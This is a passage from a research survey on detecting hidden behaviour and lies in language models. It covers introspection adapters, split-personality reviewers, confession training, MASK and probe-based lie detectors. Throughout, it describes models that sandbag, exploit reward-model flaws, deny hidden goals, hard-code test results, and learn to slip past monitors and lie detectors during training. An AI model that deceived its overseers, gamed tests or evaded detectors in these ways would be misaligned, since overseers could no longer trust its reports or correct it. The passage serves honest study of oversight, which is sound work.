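A second stage of training is meant to reduce invented reports. Shenoy and colleagues held back 10% of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on them, and had a judge model score each report from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs in which the better report $y^+$ scored at least 7 and the worse one $y^-$ at least 2 points less. Some pairs used the true description as the better report or an unrelated behaviour as the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by minimising

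$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the better report becomes more likely relative to the worse one. This stage improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

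### How well the adapters work

With only the first stage, accuracy on held-out behaviours from the training families rose with model size, from 37.7% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 77.3% on the 14B model. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more families raised the 14B model's accuracy from 20.5% with one family to 64.4% with seven. But on AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the same change raised accuracy only from 1.9% to about 10%, with no further gain after five families.

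The full method did better on AuditBench with Llama 3.3 70B. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had already reached 58.0% with plain-text continuation, so the advantage over the best black-box method may be closer to one percentage point than six. Shenoy and colleagues also used the six training families that gave the best overall results, and an auditor who didn't already know the answers couldn't choose them in the same way.

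They also tried the adapter on the rebuilt model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which exploits 52 flaws in reward models. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported trying to get high scores from a reward model, the objective behind all of them. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, so its training may have done little to teach it to identify a common cause.

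Another test used nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally on plain text. A second language model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right 57.8% of the time. This scoring was generous because wrong guesses weren't penalized. In one published success, the correct guess was that the model complies uncritically with requests, but other guesses were that it refuses some requests and that it plays down medical emergencies, a false claim the adapter often produces.

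False reports are the main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to a model with none of the training behaviours, the model tended to report some of them anyway. The two sandbagging models from Taylor and colleagues' game reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, but misaligned models that don't sandbag also did so in 15.8% of theirs. The reports usually described passwords and subjects from the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama 70B as a control.

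The adapter is also less likely to report behaviour that the model had before the copies were made. Two AuditBench behaviours appeared in 22–26% of reports when researchers added them after training the adapter, but in 8–10% when the original model already had them. This matters for released models, whose problems may come from their original training.

Still, the adapter seems to bring out information that is already in the model. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer multiplied Qwen3-14B's rate of correct reports by 2.4. In a model trained to add safety warnings, the logit lens showed related words in the middle layers even without the adapter, but they lasted to the final layer only with it. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

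### A second persona that reviews the first

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) uses an adapter to give a model an honest second persona. The adapter is off while the model answers a user, so it can't affect the answer. Afterwards, the system turns the adapter on and inserts a special token and an instruction to review the answer. The persona then writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL.

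The training reviews had to contain information an outside reader couldn't work out, or the persona would learn to imitate an outside reader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore wrote two sets of instructions for each task, one neutral and one designed to cause misbehaviour. If the task was to give feedback on an essay, the second set might tell the model not to upset the user. Claude then wrote the training review after seeing the model's answers under both sets, knowing which set had produced each answer. This produced 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models.

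The main test again used the rebuilt auditing-game model. Half of the answers exploited a reward-model flaw, and half did not.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model, without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
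| Persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Ordinary Llama, without knowing about the flaws, flagged nearly half of the exploits that Dietz and colleagues describe as invisible to outside reviewers. It had no training as a reviewer, which could explain part of the remaining gap. The published figures come from the best of two to four instructions for each set-up.

The persona clearly has knowledge that ordinary Llama lacks. In its reviews, it often names the exact flaw and sometimes cites the fictional Oxford study from the model's training documents. When asked about itself with no conversation to review, it listed habits such as requesting tips in German. But a model that knows the list of flaws can recognise one by reading the answer, without any access to why it wrote that answer.

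The last two rows of the table compare having the adapter on for the whole text with having it on only for the review. When it is on for the whole text, the model processes the conversation again and gets somewhat different activations from those that produced the answer. The review-only version reads the original activations, but it did worse. It also did worse when the training examples came from the tested model itself, averaging 87.3% against 96.0%.

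Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona uses knowledge of its original reasoning. They swapped the instructions attached to Gemma's answers, which lowered the Gemma persona's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for a Gemma persona trained and tested on Qwen's answers. Because Gemma never produced Qwen's answers, the researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets of answers may differ in other ways.

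The persona generalised to new kinds of misbehaviour. On Qwen3-14B, it scored 90.6% on topics left out of its training, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. Fabricated statistics were an exception, possibly because a model can invent a number without representing it as false.

### Rewarding a confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After answering, the model receives a system message with instructions to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

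Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the separation with a programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking. Training on the answer alone therefore favours faking it. Suppose that a denial would fool the confession judge half the time, while the judge would accept an honest admission 90% of the time, an invented figure. If each reward is worth 1, the expected totals after an attempt to cheat are:

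| How the rewards work | Deny cheating | Admit cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | $0.5+0.5=1.0$ | $0.5+0.9=1.4$ |
| Admission cancels the answer's reward | $0.5+0.5=1.0$ | $0+0.9=0.9$ |

A model gets more reward for honesty only when its report is rewarded separately from its performance on the task. The judge scoring the report doesn't need to know in advance whether the model cheated, but it must be easier to convince the judge with an honest admission than with a lie.

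OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

That is encouraging, but the judge could easily check a wrong word count once the model had pointed it out. If a model defeated its sensors in a way no judge could follow, the judge might find an honest explanation less convincing than a report that all was well, and the reward would then favour the human simulator.

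On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. If this is a share of all answers, as OpenAI's definition suggests, the share of misbehaviour that went unadmitted is higher. For example, a model that misbehaved in 40% of its answers would fail to admit 11% of its misbehaviour ($0.044/0.4$). OpenAI found that most missed cases came from real confusion about the instructions or the mistake.

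In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that confession training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests, but apparently less likely on a test of sandbagging. The prompt for that test included a statement that developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the motive is what an auditor couldn't learn from the answers alone.

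The confession experiments haven't yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether confessions use the model's internal state or only a careful reading of the transcript.

### Asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, each training prompt describes whoever will judge the answer, including that evaluator's faults. In deployment, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. This is meant to teach the model to attribute the faults in its feedback to the evaluator, so that its answers won't reflect those faults when the evaluator has none. The method doesn't ask the model to report on itself.

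In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing from four points of view, two progressive and two conservative. When the model was trained with correct labels and then given the label "unbiased", 64.8% of its answers were even-handed, compared with about 50% when the labels were missing or shuffled. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method undid only part of the damage from the biased data.

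The other experiment is closer to eliciting knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B judged a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, so agreeing was rewarded more whenever $s$ was above 1. The value of $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label described it as the evaluator's suggestibility. When the label described a strict evaluator with $s=0$, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In three of the nine training runs, the model never learned to use the label.

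In half of that range, where $s$ is below 1, evaluators in training already rewarded truthful answers more, so zero suggestibility only continued a pattern from training. With latent knowledge, however, every evaluator in training may miss the same fact. A model could then interpret an ideal evaluator as a more thorough person who would still miss it, as in ARC's counterexample to better data.

### Evidence from injected thoughts and trained confidence

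Concept injection, which Jack Lindsey introduced in late 2025, is one way to test introspection directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers steer a model towards a concept and see how this affects its answers about its own mental states. They might inject "bread", then ask whether the model notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. The researchers know the answer, and it appears nowhere in the text. Even this original study found models' introspective ability highly unreliable.

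A correct answer can also have a simpler explanation than introspection. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the topic, and a disturbance might make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* checks for the second effect with unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

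Singh and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from a change to the input text, so the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. The researchers also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input text did just as well.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated the concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 and called the overall results "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of what looks like introspection, including models' denials of having mental states because of how they represent their own identity. Shiller doesn't regard the question as settled. The models most likely to have the ability belong to companies that don't let outsiders run injection experiments on them, so Shiller thinks those companies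 should have to show that their models are different.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 before training, when the models stated their confidence in words.

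What the models had learned depended on the question. Yax and colleagues compared accuracy, the probability a model gives to the correct option, with consistency,

$$1-\frac{H}{\log m},$$

where $m$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is about 0.88. If its favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

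When models trained on arithmetic were tested on similar questions, their confidence followed their accuracy. On unfamiliar topics such as science and medicine, it more closely followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so they were often very confident about questions they reliably got wrong. A confident prediction on these topics mostly means the model has a settled answer. An outsider with access to the output probabilities could calculate how settled the answer is from a single run, so predicting it probably wouldn't count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition.

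### When a reliable correlation is enough

An introspection adapter can be useful without true introspection. If its reports match the behaviour of new models often enough, an auditor can treat them as leads and test for each behaviour directly. Split personality training can likewise catch an exploit by drawing on the model's stored knowledge of the flaws being exploited, and a model can confess to breaking an instruction by comparing its answer with the prompt. Evaluation-conditioned training requires the model to have the knowledge and respond correctly to the label, but not to describe itself.

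If two motives would have produced the same answer, a model's report of its motive is only a plausible guess unless it depends on the process that produced the answer. The same is true of a model's claim that it knew an answer was false, when nothing in the answer reveals this.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a dependence inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight it gave to each attribute. Early in training, its choices matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its own choices with a correlation of only 0.25. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was trained only on the choices.

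They then trained small adapters for new characters on top of the early and late versions, and measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for 32 faithful models and 0.08 for 32 unfaithful ones. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also recovered much more of the other task in the faithful models than in the unfaithful ones. This is some evidence that the faithful models' reports and choices had a common cause.

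However, every faithful model came from the late version and every unfaithful one from the early version, so other effects of longer training could explain part of the difference. The two groups' scores also overlap. High similarity is evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but an auditor can infer little from low similarity, and usually has to judge one model rather than two groups of 32.

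## Whether the tested models really believed otherwise

A lie detector's score is meaningful only if the answers labelled as lies really were lies. A model lies only if it believes something other than what it says, and training it to say false things doesn't guarantee this. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green. It may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But the training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce those words on cue without representing them as false. In the last two cases the model isn't lying, so a detector that doesn't flag the answer is right, although the experiment counts this as a failure. A detector that does flag it must be responding to something other than a lie.

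Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to building deception detectors is the lack of trustworthy examples. They focus mostly on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A detector would be most useful for this kind of deception, because a model that deceives strategically could adapt to ordinary safety tests, but this kind is also the hardest to label.

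### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues compare models with animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical would help tell the two apart. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

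Many of the models used to test detectors may have acted out of habit or reflex rather than planning to deceive. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The summaries would look the same either way. Smith and colleagues have a similar doubt about the "sleeper agents" that a simple probe caught so reliably, since a trigger could set off a reflex rather than a plan.

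Role-play is another source of doubt. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like the ones in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom guessed this for prompts from real applications. A model that takes the scene for fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. Asking who wrote the prompts could itself have made the model suspect a test, but it wrote the novelistic details without that question.

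In an early version of another test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user make a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This looks more like a compromise between refusing and following the format than an attempt to deceive, though a weak model might also try to deceive and fail to hide it.

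Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, then told it to stop role-playing and asked about its identity. They found it very hard to make Gemini say that it was Gemini, although the same request almost always made it drop a MASK role. The request also worked when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". So "I am Qwen" could be a pretence under one prompt and a sincere mistake under another that differs by a few words.

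### How MASK measures belief

MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples is about one proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers the neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. A judge model converts every answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

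If a model's answers to neutral prompts are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues treat it as having no belief, so it can't be lying. They count evasive answers under pressure separately. They also avoided pressure prompts that cite new evidence, because these might persuade the model instead of tempting it to lie. By this measure, the best-known models of early 2025 lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples.

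Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. On 150 examples, hand labels matched the automatic procedure's verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, whether its answer had been true, in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. This second check is weaker than it looks, because it shows that the model takes back the statement once it is out of the role, and the neutral questions had already shown much the same thing. Neither the second check nor the neutral questions show what the model believed while it was playing the role.

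MASK can also miss lies, because it checks only one proposition per example. In one scenario, an assistant for a church knows that the building has a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model admitted to "a minor pest issue" but made up the claims that it was nowhere near the sanctuary and that a professional pest control service was dealing with it. MASK recorded this as honest because the proposition was only about whether the staff knew. Smith and colleagues think such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, comparing how readily different models lie, than for using the individual labels to score a detector.

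### Ways around the problem

One option is to drop the requirement of intent and look for any statement the model believes to be false. This gives researchers many more examples, but they still have to establish what the model believes. Fine-tuning a model on documents that assert a chosen fact has the same problem, because researchers then have to check whether the model came to believe the fact. Smith and colleagues also consider hoping that a detector built on simple cases will work on strategic ones. They leave open whether it would, but say that nobody could currently demonstrate that it does.

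A model's written reasoning is better evidence, since a model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But a test made from such cases contains only deception that the model has written out. A detector that merely recognises talk of deceiving would do very well on such a test, but might miss a model that no longer needs to write its plan down.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. A chat model produces only text, so if it says two incompatible things, it's hard to know which one it believes. An agent that alters a test and then reports that its code passed has at least done something that its report conceals. Even so, this behavior could be a habit that training happened to reward.

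They also propose games in which lying sometimes helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one starts winning more after getting a lie detector, the detector is probably useful. This test needs no labelled lies, but it only works if the detector doesn't exploit the rules of the particular game. In Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have to hide who they are, so a detector could do well just by recognising who is a werewolf. The other remedies are more modest, such as varying a scenario to see whether the model's behaviour changes with what its audience believes, and studying which beliefs remain stable across prompts.

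### What the existing models may not know

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector will be one source of leads in an audit, which only requires it to respond to something that tends to accompany misbehaviour. The stronger hope is that it could support a claim like "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has this goal". Testing the stronger hope requires models with known beliefs. This is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can already catch another way.

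The survey covered seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive or underperform, including several used in the secret-keeping games and the audits.

| Family | Evidence of a contrary belief |
|---|---|
| Models that underperform without a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| The sandbagging game's models | None beyond the behaviour |
| AuditBench's models with hidden behaviours | None beyond the behaviour |
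| Models with a secret word | They give good hints, although the word never appears in training |
| Models with an encoded instruction | They follow instructions that were not in training |
| Models that underperform when a prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | They respond to new phrases of the same kinds |
| Models with a fixed belief about the user's gender | They use the belief on new questions that don't ask about it |

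Cooney and colleagues think the models in the fourth to sixth rows might have learned a pattern of inputs and outputs without any sense of having a secret. Asking whether a model has that sense is a stricter test than asking whether it uses the information, because a lie also requires the model to hold the belief while denying it.

Even the gender models did worse on harder new questions. Cooney and colleagues asked them for text such as French translations, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The original model trained to treat every user as female answered as if the user were male 23% of the time.

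Some of the difficulty comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these experiments build on. With no special training, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden aims. It answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. On questions about four of AuditBench's behaviours, none of which it had learned, it falsely confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A good method that relies on a model's reports about itself could therefore still fail on Llama.

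The answer keys can be wrong as well. In one widely used dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous science question correctly in neutral settings and wrongly when the question sounds harmful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, it disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, but spot checks by Cooney and colleagues also found a high error rate in the key.

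### Thirteen models that write down what they believe

Cooney and colleagues then trained their own models, using two that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. There were seven hidden behaviours. Four came from AuditBench: avoiding help that could harm animals, flattering Anthropic researchers, inventing academic citations, and promoting itself over rival models. Two were fixed beliefs that the user is a woman or a man, and the last was deliberately failing maths questions in English. One of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 models. The training worked like this:

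1. Write a system prompt that describes the behaviour and tells the model to think about it openly but deny it in its answers.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.7 write about 2,000 questions, some that should bring out the behaviour and some that shouldn't.
3. Collect the original model's reasoning and answers under that system prompt.
4. Have GPT-5.5 make small corrections.
5. Delete the system prompt and fine-tune the model on what remains.

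When someone asks the resulting model whether it knows their gender, the model reasons that it does but should deny it, then says it has no information. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show this belief.

This reasoning is much better evidence than a false answer alone, but the models had been trained to write this sort of reasoning, so it could itself be a learned habit. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the gender and maths models on unfamiliar tasks that involved the belief only indirectly. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new maths questions. The researchers don't report such a test for the AuditBench behaviours, which account for seven of the 13 models.

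### Four detectors on two kinds of lie

For comparison, the researchers also built a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, where a system prompt tells the model to lie or to be honest. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tried four detectors:

- The reasoning judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not its system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.
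- The Apollo probe, based on earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from the activations on factual sentences under honest and deceptive instructions. It then averages its score over the whole answer.
- The did-you-lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and reads the activations where the model answers "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no".

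All four did better on prompted lies with more capable models. The rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This is encouraging, but more capable models may simply play their assigned role more consistently.

On the trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities got much worse. The table gives the medians.

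| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROC figures are less bleak because they don't depend on a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary chat, which evidently put it in the wrong place for the trained models. The Apollo probe still ranks lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but someone with no labelled lies from the model wouldn't know where to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues also found an apparent error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' earlier code set its thresholds. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers caught in one role-playing test from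 96% to 73.2%.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the poor results, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt about the user's gender without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85, so its poor result on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning.

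The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, far ahead of the rest. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which the judge reads. On prompted lies, it scored 0.98 for several strong reasoning models, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 for Gemma 2 9B, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. So we can't infer from the 0.82 how well it would do against a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its beliefs.

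### What 0.82 means when lies are rare

Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest answers equal weight, but in ordinary use most answers are honest. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 statements are lies and that the detector is wrong about 18% of the lies and 18% of the honest statements:

| | 100 lies | 9,900 honest statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 82 | 1,782 |
| No alarm | 18 | 8,118 |

Only 82 of the 1,864 alarms, about 4%, are right. Someone who investigated every alarm would check more than 20 honest statements for each lie.

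The balance between the two kinds of error matters. A detector that catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements also has a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It would raise 65 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. The second detector is much more practical for finding leads in an audit, even though it misses more lies.

Neither of them is enough to support the stronger hope. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is lying when it denies having some goal. If a detector with false positive and false negative rates of 18% doesn't flag the denial, that chance falls to 18%. A second reading without a flag would lower it to under 5% if its errors were independent of the first, but two readings of the same model by the same detector are likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

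### Detectors that learn the wrong signal

Doubtful labels may also explain some of the results in Anthropic's 2026 study. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, fine-tuned detectors did little better than prompting, and larger models with only a prompt often beat them. At first, Hopkins and colleagues labelled an answer as a sycophantic lie if a hint about the user's opinion moved it towards that opinion. But adding a hint sometimes changes an answer at random, in either direction, so they labelled some random changes as lies. In a related setting, which tests whether models judge text more favourably when it is presented as their own, 46% of the labels proved unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them.

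Drawing on Smith and colleagues' argument, they suggest that some of these lies were reflexes, and that a model playing a company spokesman may hold different beliefs while in that role. A detector trained on such examples would learn to recognise flattery or a change of role. They didn't test either explanation. Random labelling errors can't fully explain why the detectors did worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, because the same detectors did very well on familiar kinds, and no detector can learn to predict random errors. Systematic errors are a more plausible explanation, since a detector can learn them from one kind of lie and then fail on another kind where they don't apply.

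Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest that Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran in July 2026, gave a similar picture. It drew 19 teams and labelled lies much as MASK does. EleutherAI, which took part, later tried five of its linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but was significantly inverted on at least one other, giving lies lower deception scores than honest answers. An inverted probe is informative only to someone who knows it's inverted, and finding that out requires labelled lies of the new kind.

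Methods that read only text did almost as well as those that could also read activations. EleutherAI's final AUROC on the contest's validation data was 0.926 with text alone and 0.945 with access to the model's internals. Its text-only method used a small judge model that answered the question itself, broke the tested model's reply into separate claims, and decided whether the reply was honest. This is partly fact-checking, which works if the judge and the tested model have the same knowledge.

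EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of them correctly five times out of five and the other half wrongly every time. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, in which the model says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first half and true for the second. Three judge models distinguished the false replies from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66–0.76, even though the wording was identical. Simply checking whether a judge could itself answer the question did better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

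So a judge can seem to detect what another model believes when it is really using its own knowledge. That may be good enough for trivia, but it won't help with ELK's original problem, where the AI knows something that nobody checking it knows.

The contest's definition also covered some odd lies. One response said that Ankara is in Turkey, announced that it would give a deceptive answer, and then placed the city in Luxembourg. This counted as a lie, even though it could hardly have misled anyone, because the last claim contradicts the model's belief.

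### Using a detector to train the model

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a developer uses a lie detector during training as well as for audits. They avoided the question of what the model believed by counting an answer as deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. For example, a company assistant's answer counted as deceptive if it denied an incident that appeared in its own log.

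In this set-up, simulated raters prefer a lie they haven't noticed to the truth, but strongly dislike a lie that the detector has flagged. The model can therefore earn more reward in training by becoming honest or by finding lies that the detector misses. Both happened, depending on the training method.

Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of the lies, because the training data then contained few undetected lies. It was also more likely when the model learned from ready-made pairs of answers. A model that tries out its own answers and gets a reward for each one can discover what gets past the detector. In that kind of training, penalising the model for moving away from an earlier, honest version of itself also helped. When this penalty was very weak, the answers shrank to a stock phrase with a few details filled in, which the detector didn't flag.

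*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, where both researchers work, warns that a model that learns to evade detection could also make future detectors ineffective. The danger extends beyond simulated raters. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that models also learned to evade a detector in a more realistic programming environment, where they cheated by writing the expected test results into their code.

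Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. They also advise using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on relevant data, but that rate is hard to establish when the labels are in doubt. A developer who measured it on prompted lies could easily overestimate it, since the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested did well on prompted lies but missed much of what the trained models were hiding.
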